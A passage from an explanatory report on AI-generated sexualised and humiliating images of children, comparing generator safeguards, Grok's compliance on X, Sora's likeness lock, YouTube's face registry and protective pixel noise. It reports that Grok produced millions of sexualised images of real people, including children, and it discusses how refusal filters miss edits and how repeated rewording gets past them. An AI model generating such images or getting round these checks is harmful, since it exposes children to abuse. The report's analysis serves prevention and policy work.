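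UNICEF Innocenti notes that its figures may be too low because children may not know that an image exists. The figures also overstate abuse between minors if read as a measure of it, because they include images made by anyone. Across all types of technology-facilitated sexual abuse in the nine countries, other children were responsible for over a quarter of cases and adults for about a third, but the report does not give this split for AI-generated images.

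Surveys suggest that boys are depicted more often than press coverage implies. Nearly all the depicted pupils in the well-known school cases are girls, and 74% of the deepfake makers in Thorn's survey said they had depicted females. Yet 10% of the younger teenage boys in that survey said somebody had made a sexual deepfake of them, as high a rate as among young adult women. Among those in Common Sense Media's survey who had seen AI sexual content, 28% of boys and 19% of girls had seen some of themselves or people they knew.

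Blackmail by strangers may be part of the explanation. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* describes offenders who fake an explicit image of a child and threaten to release it, and teenage boys are frequent targets of sexual blackmail for money. Boys may also be making such pictures of themselves or each other as jokes, or hiding from schools and reporters that they are victims. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations.

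### Is the problem growing?

Probably, but the most widely quoted evidence is poor. It comes from the CyberTipline, the US reporting service for child sexual exploitation, which NCMEC runs. Reports with a link to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC breaks down the last figure as follows, with each number a minimum:

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Reports |
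|---|---|
| Amazon's submissions, with no actionable information | 1,100,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering an abusive file with AI, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| AI's role unclear | 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
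| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |

Amazon scanned the data it uses to train AI models for copies of known abuse images and reported the matches. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* discusses the first 380,000 of these reports, from the first half of 2025. According to Amazon, none of them concerned AI-generated material, and its deliberately loose matching produced many false positives. People mistook the reports for evidence of AI-generated images partly because the reporting form had a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which a company could tick for a finished AI image, a typed request or an old photograph in a training set.

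NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* also gives a narrower figure of 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated CSAM. That total matches the sum of three rows in the table, and four fifths of it comes from the row on users engaging with or altering existing abusive files.

Reports rose steeply even when Amazon's are excluded. In November 2026, the research institute Childlight cited an increase from 4,700 reports to more than 400,000, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026), which notes that reports are not the same as victims or images. Some of the rise may reflect more abuse, but a company that starts scanning more files would produce a similar increase.

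None of these categories separates minors from adults. NCMEC mentions that classmates often use nudify apps on each other but does not count the cases. Its data probably also miss many of them, because companies sent over 99% of the 21.3 million CyberTipline reports in 2025, and the operator of a nudify app has little reason to report its own customers.

British data suggest an increase but have the same limitation. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, reports that it found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* is more relevant here because it covers under-18s who report sexual imagery of themselves and say that it is fake or manipulated. But a child who reports a picture may not know whether a classmate or a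 stranger made it.

A survey that asked the same question every year would give a better answer. Thorn surveys minors annually, but its *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) includes sexual deepfakes only in a combined figure. It found that 45% of teenagers had had at least one of several online sexual experiences, which also include receiving sexual messages and sharing their own nudes.

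### Why they do it and where they find the tools

Almost all the evidence on motives comes from Thorn's 24 makers. They described curiosity, peer pressure, arousal and revenge. One 15-year-old boy wrote that he did it "just to see what it would look like." Twenty-four people are too few to show how common each motive is.

Some teenagers may also think the pictures are harmless. Among those in Common Sense Media's survey who had seen AI-generated sexual content, 23% agreed that it does less harm than real pornography because "no one gets hurt". Thorn asked specifically about deepfakes of real people, and 84% said these harm the person shown. The other 16% said they do no harm or that it depends on the situation. Of this group, 40% said they would be more likely to see harm if viewers believed the image was real, and about a third said the same if it couldn't be removed from the internet.

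The people in Thorn's research who had made these images mostly accessed their tools through social media, search engines and app stores, though about 30% had not needed to download anything. They named specialised AI generators, but also ordinary photo editors and social platforms, which they may have used to find the original photo or share the result. A ban on nudify apps would not cover all of these products. Age limits may not have been much of an obstacle either, since 47% of the minors in Thorn's 2025 survey had used at least one platform before reaching its minimum age.

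### Sharing and self-protection

In Common Sense Media's survey, the most common sharing channels were disappearing posts, group chats and direct messages, followed by in-person sharing at school, at 37%. Platforms cannot see images shared in person. No other channel, including public posts on social media, exceeded 27%.

Only a third of the teenagers who had shared AI sexual content, or knew somebody who had, said it showed friends or peers. Among teenagers who had seen such content, 43% of 13- to 14-year-olds had received some from a friend or somebody they knew, compared with 29% of 15- to 17-year-olds.

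Among teenagers, 71% of girls and 62% of boys worry about appearing in a sexual deepfake, far higher than any estimate of actual victims except Steel's. Some of the worried teenagers make their accounts private or post less, and 38% take more care over what their pictures show. Others avoid pictures that show their face, or add only people they know personally, though that still lets in classmates.

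Common Sense Media does not report whether teenagers who took such steps were depicted less often, so it is unknown whether the steps help. The 14% of worried teenagers who have given up posting pictures of themselves altogether make up about 9% of all the teenagers it surveyed, a larger share than the 6% in Thorn's survey who said somebody had made a sexual deepfake of them.

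## Can a generator refuse to undress or degrade a real person?

A company that runs its own image generator can refuse most attempts to make nude pictures of real people. In OpenAI's tests of its recent models, about 1% or less of the prompts designed to produce forbidden sexual images got an image past the filters. Edits that only put someone in a bikini or a suggestive pose are harder to catch, and an edit that only makes a classmate look ridiculous may not be abuse at all. These refusals don't stop someone who runs a downloaded model without its filters.

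### What a generator can check

The earliest safeguard is choosing which pictures a model trains on. OpenAI uses classifiers to reduce explicit material in its training data, including sexual content involving minors, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. Such filtering is imperfect. Ding and colleagues cite researchers who found pornography, non-consensual intimate images or known CSAM in general-purpose image datasets, and others who found that models can produce CSAM even after developers filter the data. Leaving all pictures of children out of the training data would do little to prevent abusive edits of real photos, because the uploaded photo already shows the child's face. A model can also learn what a bikini looks like from ordinary holiday pictures, which a filter for explicit material would keep.

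When someone uses the product, the first check is on the text of the request. OpenAI uses a language model to check each request against its policies before the image model receives it. This can stop blunt requests, but an instruction to change an outfit, harmless when the photo shows a shop mannequin, may be abusive when it shows a classmate.

A generator that accepts uploads therefore has to check the photo as well. OpenAI (2025) listed editing uploaded pictures among the new risks when it built image generation into its GPT-4o model. The software has to determine whether the photo shows a real person and whether that person looks under 18 (depicted-minor detection). People find the first judgement hard too. When Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) labelled 200 conversations with Grok, the chatbot on the social platform X, for *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, they sometimes disagreed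 because they could not tell whether a picture showed a real person. A cautious company could treat every realistic photo as showing a real person, since a mistake would only stop the user from editing a picture of an invented one. It's harder to choose a safe default for age, because many 17-year-olds and 19-year-olds could pass for each other's age.

ChatGPT Images 2.5 also analyses the photo and the instruction together, as the outfit example requires. Finally, a monitoring model checks the finished picture before the user sees it and blocks it if it breaks the rules, however innocent the request sounded.

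OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), which covers the previous version, reports results for each of these layers. The company wrote prompts meant to produce every kind of forbidden image, including violent and sexual ones, and measured how many of the rule-breaking images each layer would have caught. In "thinking" mode, the model reasons about the request before generating an image.

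| Mode | Rule-breaking pictures | Caught by prompt check | Caught by image check | Caught by at least one | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 685 of 3,112 | 77.2% | 87.3% | 96.1% | 27 |
| Thinking | 464 of 6,944 | 47.8% | 76.9% | 87.5% | 58 |

In standard mode, the two checks together missed far fewer pictures than either did alone. If their errors were unrelated, about 20 pictures would have gotten past both. The actual number was 27, so a picture that gets past one check is somewhat more likely to get past the other, and a third check of the same kind would probably catch a smaller share of the remaining pictures than it would catch if used alone.

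The filters caught a much smaller share of rule-breaking pictures in thinking mode, but the model also produced far fewer of them, because OpenAI had trained it to turn harmful requests into safe ones. The share of all attempts that ended in an undetected rule-breaking picture was almost the same, at 0.9% in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode. That share is a better basis for comparing products than a filter's catch rate.

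OpenAI reported results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 by subject. On sexual prompts, the main model's safeguards let through a forbidden picture 0.52% of the time, compared with 2.07% for the previous version, a difference OpenAI found was not statistically significant. The percentages fit a test of 193 prompts in which one forbidden picture got through with the new model and four with the old one. With so few failures, the new model's true rate could be several times higher.

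OpenAI says it runs several sets of evaluations for higher-risk categories around minors, but neither card gives an error rate for them or the share of harmless requests that the filters wrongly refuse. A fixed set of test prompts also can't reproduce everything determined users will try. Ding and colleagues cite a WIRED investigation which found that people had used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to alter photos of clothed women to show them in bikinis.

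### Asking about consent before age

A company that allows sexualised edits of adults has to know who is an adult. A simpler rule is to refuse any edit that makes a real person look more undressed or more sexual than in the original photo, unless that person has proved their consent. Under this rule, misjudging the person's age matters far less.

Suppose makers request 100 sexualised edits of photos of 16-year-olds. The age software mistakes the person in 20 of them for an adult, and the filter for sexualised content misses 10% of the edits. If only minors are protected, an edit succeeds when either check fails. The age error lets 20 through and the content filter misses 8 of the other 80, so 28 succeed. Under the consent rule, only the 10 that the content filter misses succeed. If the age software misjudged 40 photos instead of 20, 46 edits would succeed under the minors-only rule and still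 10 under the consent rule. These figures are invented, and they assume that the two checks fail independently and that nobody fakes consent.

A typed statement such as "this is me" would not be enough, because a classmate could type it too. The user would have to prove that the face in the photo is their own. The company would also have to check the user's age, since a minor cannot validly consent to a sexual image, but checking the age of someone who is present and can show a document is much easier than guessing it from a stranger's photo.

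The rule would probably block little legitimate use. Users presented themselves as the person shown in only 57 of the 1,526 conversations in which Fontana and colleagues confirmed that Grok had sexualised somebody on request. People may make more such requests about themselves in private conversations, which the researchers could not see. Some swimwear sellers would have to get their models' consent through the generator, which is a modest burden for a business.

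OpenAI's policies already forbid sexual deepfakes of real people of any age. The EU's AI Act now bans AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A separate ban on systems that generate CSAM has no exception for consent.

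The bans cover general-purpose generators as well as nudify apps. A provider breaks the law if such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of its system and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and correct reported misuse. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, and the higher figure is the limit for large companies. The bans have applied only since 2 December 2026, so it is too early to know whether they reduce abuse.

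The ban's wording may not cover fake swimwear pictures. A picture of somebody in a bikini does not obviously show "intimate parts", and the consent provision doesn't count edits that leave the exposure of those parts unchanged. A company that wants to protect a 15-year-old from these pictures should therefore set a stricter rule than the ban seems to require.

### Grok on X

Grok, a chatbot developed by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, shows what can happen when a large social platform has a built-in image editor with weak refusals. X integrated Grok in December 2024. A year later, xAI introduced a feature that let users alter photos of real people with a short written request.

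Fontana and colleagues point out that Grok combined steps that people had previously taken one at a time, from finding a tool to posting the picture. The photo was often already on X, and the user could reply to it with a request. Grok then posted the result publicly in the same thread, so a single request both created and published the picture.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok generated on X between 29 December and 9 January. It classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That implies about 3 million sexualised images over the whole period. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that this estimate includes about 23,000 images of children. The New York Times (2026) estimated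 a more conservative 1.8 million, counting only women. It also found that the images from those few days outnumbered the collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites.

The estimate for children is based on about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone means the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Red Hot Cyber reports that an AI model first classified the images and the researchers then checked every image of a child by hand. It also reports that some of the altered images were school photos of girls. The people who requested those images are unknown, so the images cannot be counted as abuse between minors. CCDH's categories also don't show whether each person was real or had consented.

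X first responded on 9 January by limiting image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers, the partial paywall mentioned earlier. On 14 January it announced technical restrictions to stop users from editing real people into revealing clothing. Engadget cites reports that the separate Grok app could still undress people after that. It also reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still online on 15 January.

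Outside pressure continued for months. In April, NBC News reported that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, as Ding and colleagues note. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform. In October, the British regulator Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation.

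The European Commission also opened an investigation in early 2026, which was still unresolved in December. That month, Vergnolle (2026) criticised X's safety work in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. Internal documents reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports to the EU never assessed Grok and treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of age assurance and minors' access to X.

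### What happened after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, measured how often Grok still complied with requests for sexualised pictures of real people between 19 February and 27 March 2026. They collected about 2 million public conversations, of which 51,477 included an image Grok had generated, and could analyse 50,041 of these. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to ask for such a picture and Grok seemed to comply. One of the researchers reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. Without the 57 requests from people who said they were the person shown, the share is 2.94%.

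The true share may be higher. To check how many cases the AI model missed, the researchers labelled 100 conversations that it had flagged and 100 that it had not. The published results suggest that it missed one. If it missed one in every 100 of the roughly 47,000 unflagged conversations, there would be about 470 more cases, and the share would rise from 3% to about 4%. This estimate is imprecise because it relies on a single missed case.

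Private individuals made up 22.7% of the people targeted, behind content creators at 25.1% and celebrities at 23.9%. These shares are very uncertain because the AI model's role labels matched the researchers' only 52% of the time, and it often confused private individuals with content creators. The researchers consider 22.7% conservative, but labeling errors could have raised or lowered it. They did not measure the targets' ages, so the number of minors among them is unknown.

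CCDH's 65% and the Delft team's 3% measure different things, so the gap between them does not show a 95% fall. CCDH counted all sexualised images, while the Delft team counted only conversations in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and got one. All the Delft data come from after X's restrictions, so there is no clean before-and-after comparison. The 3% also doesn't measure how often Grok refused, because the researchers selected conversations in which it had produced an image. X presumably has the records to answer these questions, but it declined the team's request for data in late 2025.

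The Grok case is good evidence that people make sexualised images in very large numbers when a tool is easy to use and built into a platform they already use. The Delft results show that the announced restrictions did not stop the abuse, though how much they reduced it is unknown.

### How good would a filter have to be?

Imagine a filter that catches 90% of abusive conversations and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. On the Delft figures, it would do the following:

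| | Abusive | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 1,373 | 485 | 1,858 |
| Allowed | 153 | 48,030 | 48,183 |
| Total | 1,526 | 48,515 | 50,041 |

About a quarter of the blocked conversations would be harmless. That seems acceptable if the filter only refuses requests, because it would stop almost three sexualised images for every harmless edit it blocked. With that many mistakes, though, the filter would be a poor basis for reporting users to the police or closing their accounts without human review.

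The balance depends on how common abuse is. If 0.3% of the conversations were abusive, the same filter would block about 135 abusive ones and 499 harmless ones, so nearly four fifths of its blocks would be mistakes. The 1% error rate may also be hard to achieve. The AI model in the Delft study was deliberately sensitive, and it flagged 1,117 conversations that the human reviewer rejected, about 2.3% of the conversations without a confirmed case.

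A 90% catch rate is also a poor guide to how often a persistent user will succeed. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, somebody who tried five times would have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and rewording a refused request may raise or lower the chances. But if the generator keeps no record of refusals, the user gets another chance with each attempt.

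This is one reason to judge the whole conversation instead of each edit. After refusing to sexualise a photo, the generator could refuse all further edits of the same person in that conversation. It could also compare each new picture with the original upload as well as the previous version, so that small changes cannot add up to a picture it would have refused to make in one step. Fontana and colleagues recommend checking the whole conversation because many of the edits look harmless on their own. Three quarters of the confirmed cases combined at least two kinds of change, such as clothing and pose. However, some users may have requested these changes in a single edit, which a check on that edit alone might have caught.

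Limits on accounts would help with repeat offenders. In the Delft data, 839 users were responsible for the 1,526 cases, and the nine most active users were responsible for a fifth of the cases. If X had suspended each user after their first confirmed case, it would have prevented 687 cases, or 45%, provided that nobody opened a new account. The other 839 were first cases, which only a refusal could have prevented. A teenager's single picture of a classmate would be one of these first cases.

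### When the edit is only humiliating

A picture that makes a boy look very fat could be part of a running joke in his wrestling team, where he makes similar pictures of his teammates, or it could come from someone who has mocked his weight since September. The finished picture looks the same in both cases, as with the canteen clip described earlier, and the uploaded photo and the instruction may also be the same.

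People don't always agree about sexual images, even though the standard for them is clearer. The three Delft researchers had agreement scores (Fleiss' kappa) of about 0.73 on their 200 test conversations, where 1 is perfect agreement. Missing context caused some of the disagreements. The researchers also differed over whether some pictures were intimate, and they could not establish whether the person shown had consented. People would probably agree less about whether a picture humiliates somebody.

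OpenAI's test results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 don't show how often it produces humiliating pictures of real people. The category that includes "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" also covers religious satire and attempts to get round the filters. Forbidden pictures got through on 1.64% of the prompts in that category as a whole. The new EU bans cover only intimate and sexual material.

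A filter for humiliation would probably block far more jokes than abuse. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 funny edits of schoolmates are bullying, and a filter catches 70% of these but wrongly blocks 10% of the rest. It would stop 35 cases of bullying and 995 jokes. These numbers are invented, but any filter with a substantial error rate will have this problem if most edits are friendly. Teenagers whose jokes are refused may also move to a generator with fewer safeguards against sexual images.

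A generator can still apply some rules that don't depend on the relationship. It could refuse realistic pictures that show an apparent minor badly injured, on the toilet or committing a crime. Few friendly jokes need that much realism, and a realistic picture of a crime could pass for evidence. It could allow more in obvious cartoons, which nobody will mistake for photos. Sometimes the user also reveals the purpose, for example by asking for a slur as a caption.

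Repeated mocking edits of the same boy are another possible sign of bullying, but a weak one, because best friends may make them too. The company can compare pictures within one conversation and then delete the comparison, but to recognise the boy across conversations, it would have to store data about the face of a child who has never used its product.

The consent rule would remove the ambiguity, but it would block many more harmless edits here than it does for sexual images. A generator that refused every realistic edit of another person without proof of consent would stop the bullying, but also the wrestling joke and the silly birthday picture. Jiao and colleagues' proposal to turn such editing off by default for minors would have a similar effect on young users. Whether either restriction is justified depends on how often these edits hurt somebody, and the surveys of teenagers described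 above measured only sexual content.

Sexual edits are also hard to separate from merely humiliating ones. Fontana and colleagues found changes of pose or camera angle in a fifth of the confirmed cases, and a pose can sexualise someone who is fully dressed. The dancing videos at Radnor could have been either sexual or merely humiliating, depending on the movements. For a realistic video of an apparent minor, a generator should treat doubtful cases as sexual, because a wrong refusal only deprives the user of a joke.

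The messaging app can assess the remaining cases better than the generator can, because it can check how many people are about to receive the picture and whether any of them has already blocked or reported the sender.

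## Do likeness locks protect a child who never used the product?

Likeness locks can protect a child who never used the product if the product refuses to generate any real person who hasn't agreed. The child then doesn't have to register or even know that the product exists. A registry, by contrast, protects only people who have submitted their faces, and YouTube's registry doesn't accept minors. Two other measures, adding imperceptible noise to photos and taking pupils' photos off school websites, don't depend on the generator's developer, but a classmate can still use any picture they don't cover.

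### How Sora's lock worked

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI videos. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the app blocked videos of real people, except users who had enrolled their own likeness through a feature called "cameo", later renamed "characters". At launch, it also restricted uploads of pictures of photorealistic people.

The upload rule probably did the most to protect a child who had never heard of Sora. A video model may have learned a famous actor's face from its training data, so a written request can be enough to produce a recognisable copy. But the model is unlikely to have learned what a particular 14-year-old looks like, so a classmate who wants her in a video has to upload a picture of her, and Sora was designed not to accept one.

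Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) describes how users enrolled by following instructions on camera, a live check intended to prevent impersonation. They could then lend their likeness to others. Engadget's *OpenAI's character cameos will let you put pets and original personas* lists the permission settings as "Only me", "People I approve", "Mutuals" and "Everyone".

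Sora notified people when somebody used their likeness. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) says they could see every video that included their likeness, even other users' drafts, and could delete or report any of them. They could withdraw permission at any time, and blocking an account stopped it from using their likeness. A stricter mode limited major changes to their appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations. Few other controls so directly address videos that humiliate someone without showing nudity, but this mode protected only enrolled users who switched it on.

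Teenagers could enrol too. By default, their likeness was set to "Only me" or "People I approve", according to *Is Sora 2 safe for kids?*, a guide from Qustodio, which sells parental-control software. OpenAI also limited how others could use a teenager's likeness, and applied tighter filters when its software detected a possible minor in an uploaded picture or enrolment video. Adults could not start a conversation with a teenager, and parents could turn off direct messages. Parents could not see who had access to their child's likeness, as Common Sense Media (2025) noted when it rated Sora an "unacceptable risk" for teenagers.

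### What went wrong

The lock failed for some famous people, including the actor Bryan Cranston, whose likeness users put in videos without his consent. In October 2025 OpenAI, Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent-industry groups issued a joint statement on protecting voices and likenesses, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). A schoolgirl was probably less exposed to this failure, since the model would not have learned to reproduce her face, but she would have had no union or agent to take up her case.

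Enrolled users had different problems. The journalist Katie Notopoulos let everyone use her likeness and found that a stranger had made a video of her pregnant. The stranger's profile contained many similar videos of other women, which Notopoulos recognised as fetish content. Willison, in *Sora might have a ’pervert’ problem on its hands*, doubts that any classifier could protect people from this, because there are so many fetishes. A filter for bullying has much the same difficulty, because bullying also takes many forms.

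The Decoder's *OpenAI brings more control to Sora* reports that OpenAI responded to criticism of abusive deepfakes by letting users ban certain words or keep their likeness out of political content. Such settings require users to predict how somebody will mock them. Checking afterwards also takes work. Ezarik, an enrolled creator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that she monitored the use of her likeness so she could "delete anything that crosses a line". That may be reasonable for somebody who makes videos for a living, but a 13-year-old would be checking what her friends had made of her, and others might see a published video before she deleted it.

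OpenAI's tests suggest that its filters for sexual content worked fairly well for enrolled people. On adversarial prompts, they blocked 98.4% of the sexual videos that used somebody's likeness and wrongly blocked 2.4% of the harmless ones. The system card gives no results for bullying or for how often the lock failed to block the likeness of someone who had not enrolled.

By March 2026, OpenAI had loosened the rule that mattered most for children outside the app by letting users turn photos of family and friends into videos if they attested that the people shown had consented. A boy with a classmate's photo could attest to her consent without asking her. OpenAI said it moderated these videos more strictly than those made with an enrolled likeness, and pictures of children and young-looking people more strictly still. Sexual videos may therefore have remained hard to make. But the product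 had previously blocked all videos of her, and it now relied on filters to recognise harmful scenes, which is much harder when a scene is humiliating but not sexual.

OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* also says that outside developers' access will end on 24 September and that OpenAI will permanently delete users' data after any final export period. No published study appears to have measured whether the lock reduced abuse between minors during the seven months the app was available.

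Google now offers a narrower form of consented likeness than Sora does. *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps* requires account holders to be at least 18 and to record their own face and voice, and it tells users not to let minors record themselves. YouTube has the same age limit for its avatars and lets only the owner use an avatar to make original videos. This avoids Sora's problem of friends being able to use one another's likeness. But on both services, deleting an avatar does not remove videos its owner has already published.

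An avatar feature works as a likeness lock only if the product also controls other ways of generating a person. Gemini's users needed only a photo to make the bikini edits described earlier. A strict live check on avatars cannot protect a girl if the photo editor in the same product accepts her picture.

### Consent under pressure from friends

A live check can show that the right person is in front of the camera, but not that she is willing or understands what she is agreeing to. Suppose five friends at a sleepover have enrolled and are making videos of one another. The sixth might follow the on-screen instructions only because refusing would spoil the evening, or because her friends told her it was just a filter. The company would record valid consent in both cases.

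Agreeing to lend a likeness is also different from agreeing to a particular video. Common Sense Media warned that friends could show a teenager in situations she never agreed to. It also found that the measures meant to stop others from downloading these videos were easy to get around, so a copy could survive even if she withdrew her permission.

A company that lets teenagers enrol could reduce this pressure in several ways:

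- The teenager could approve each video before Sora or a similar app generates it, instead of giving a friend standing permission. She would then judge a specific request without first having to see herself in it.
- Permission could expire after a day. Ending it would then take no action on her part, and her friends would have no reason to treat it as an insult.
- The app could give the same neutral message whether she had declined, ignored the request or never enrolled, so that her friends could not tell which.

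These ideas are untested with teenagers. The neutral message would not help much if the friend asking were sitting next to her and could see her phone. A teenager who has to approve 20 videos a week may stop reading the requests.

The simpler choice is not to let minors enrol. If the product refuses to generate people by default, friends could not pressure a teenager who cannot enrol into giving them permission to use their likeness. Teenagers could not star in their own videos, which is a real but modest loss. The rule would still depend on age assurance, because a 15-year-old with an adult account could enrol anyway.

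### Registries that search for a face

YouTube's likeness detection looks for a person after somebody has made and uploaded a video. The person first records a short selfie video, which YouTube uses to create a template, a mathematical description of the face. Its software then scans each new upload once for matching faces and lists possible matches for the person to review. It doesn't scan older videos.

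According to YouTube, only people over 18 who own or manage a channel can set up its likeness tool. They must also supply a government-issued identity document, and verification can take up to five days. A child could not enrol even if her parents agreed and her classmates were repeatedly posting videos of her.

According to *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026), YouTube opened its system to creators in its revenue-sharing programme in October 2025, to a pilot group of officials, political candidates and journalists in March 2026, and to entertainers and their agencies in April. In May it extended access to all adult creators, though still not in every country (Rijo, 2026). *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that the system has since added voice to its face matching. *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI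 likeness detection tool* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that TikTok was testing a similar tool for creators in July. So far, the expansion has favoured people with a public profile and offered little to those known only within their school.

Enrolled people can file a privacy complaint asking YouTube to remove a match, but YouTube may refuse, for example because the video is parody or satire. Since August 2026 they have also been able to make a "likeness claim", which can block a video completely. Rijo reports that uploaders can dispute such a claim on the grounds that the person consented, that the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, that nobody altered it with AI, or that the person doesn't appear in it. A boy who had pressured a classmate into agreeing could dispute the claim by saying the classmate consented.

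Opening this registry to minors would help with some public videos, but not with most of the known school cases, because pupils shared those pictures privately. The list can also include real footage. That is a small nuisance for most adults, but a teenager whose friends constantly post clips of her might have to search through dozens of real ones to find the fake.

False matches would become more common as the registry grew, because the software would have to compare every face with more templates. Suppose it wrongly matches two different people once in every 10 million comparisons. With 10,000 people enrolled, about one face in 1,000 would produce a false match. With a million children enrolled, it would be nearly one in ten:

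1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

The error rate is hypothetical. A company could make its matching stricter, but it would then miss more fakes. A false match would also show one child a stranger's video, possibly of another child.

YouTube already scans the faces of children who appear in videos, because it has to examine every face to find the enrolled ones. It says it discards the data for everyone else immediately and cannot identify them. It keeps an enrolled person's face template and full legal name for up to three years after their last sign-in, unless they leave the system earlier. A leak from a registry of children would be especially serious, because they cannot change their faces as they would a password.

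### Registration or refusal by default?

A generator could also use a registry, by refusing to depict anyone on it. Unlike YouTube's search, this would act before the harm, but it still wouldn't protect any child whose family hadn't enrolled her. The table compares this approach with refusal by default.

| | Refuse only registered people | Refuse everyone who hasn't enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Child who does nothing | Not protected | Protected in that product |
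| Whose face data the company needs | Every protected child's | Only that of people who want to appear |
| What the software must recognise | Who the person is | Whether the picture shows a real person |
| Legitimate uses it blocks | Few | Many |
| Effect on other products | None, unless they use the registry | None, unless they adopt the rule |

A partly filled registry could protect more children than it lists. If 20% of a school's pupils were registered and a boy tried to make pictures of ten girls chosen at random, there would be an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one of them was registered. A generator that stopped all his edits after the first match would then protect some of the unregistered girls. But if he wanted a picture of only one girl, the chance would be 20%. These figures are also optimistic because families who hear about a registry and trust a company with their child's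 face are probably alike, and their children may go to the same few schools.

Refusal by default is the better design for minors. It protects a child whose parents have never heard of nudify apps, and it doesn't require a database of children's faces. The software has to detect a realistic person, which is difficult in some cases, but it doesn't have to identify her. Users who want to appear in their own pictures provide the biometric data in exchange for that ability.

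The main objection to a likeness lock is that it would block many harmless pictures. OpenAI presented its March 2026 change as a way to let people make videos of their families and friends, and many users presumably wanted that. A general-purpose generator could limit the lock to the riskiest requests. It could refuse sexualised edits of anyone without proven consent, require enrolment for realistic video and cloned voices, and permit obvious cartoons. The sleepover friends could then still turn one another into cartoon penguins, but they could not make a convincing video of one of them confessing to something.

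Neither design restricts companies that ignore it, as the operators of nudify apps would. A lock in a mainstream product can therefore prevent casual abuse by people using a convenient tool already on their phone, but someone determined to make abusive content may use another product. A lock can also disappear quickly. Within seven months, OpenAI introduced a strict lock in Sora, loosened it and closed the product.

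### Invisible noise in photos

Some researchers have tried to protect the photo itself, whichever generator the maker chooses. Before a photo goes online, software makes changes to its pixels that are too small for people to notice but are designed to disrupt an image-editing model. If this worked reliably, a girl could post an ordinary-looking picture that a nudify app could not use.

*BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) tested four such methods against nudification in November 2026. It used 648 generated pictures of clothed, fictional adults, three for each combination of two genders, 27 nationalities and four backgrounds. It avoided photos of real people because processing them this way could cause harm even with consent.

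Their main score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

score = 1 − (N + E) / 2

N is 1 if software detects nudity in the edited picture and 0 if it doesn't. E measures exposed skin on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers averaged the scores across all the pictures. Under ideal conditions, the best method scored 0.951, compared with 0.489 for unprotected pictures, so the noise helped. Under realistic variation, the method's score fell to 0.283.

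A score of 0.283 means that N and E added up to 1.434 on average. Since E cannot exceed 1, N must have averaged at least 0.434. The software therefore detected nudity in at least 43% of the edited pictures, even with the best available protection. Under ideal conditions, it detected nudity in at most 10%.

Earlier papers on protective noise reported better results partly because they compared edited pictures pixel by pixel rather than measuring nudity. Qiwei and colleagues found almost no correlation between one such pixel measure and nudity (r = −0.16). A seller can therefore truthfully say that its noise changes an editing model's output, although that output may still be a nude picture of the girl. The researchers tested only one editing model, and scores could differ with others. A product that promises to make children's photos "AI-proof" would still need much stronger evidence than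 this.

Even perfect noise would protect only the pictures it was added to. If a girl protects 39 of the 40 pictures of herself online, a classmate can use the last one, or photograph her at lunch. A social platform could spare her the work by adding noise to every upload automatically, but it couldn't add noise to pictures already saved on other people's phones. Offering noise as a setting or a separate app would shift the burden onto worried teenagers, which would be particularly bad if they posted more because they believed it had made them safe.

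### School photos

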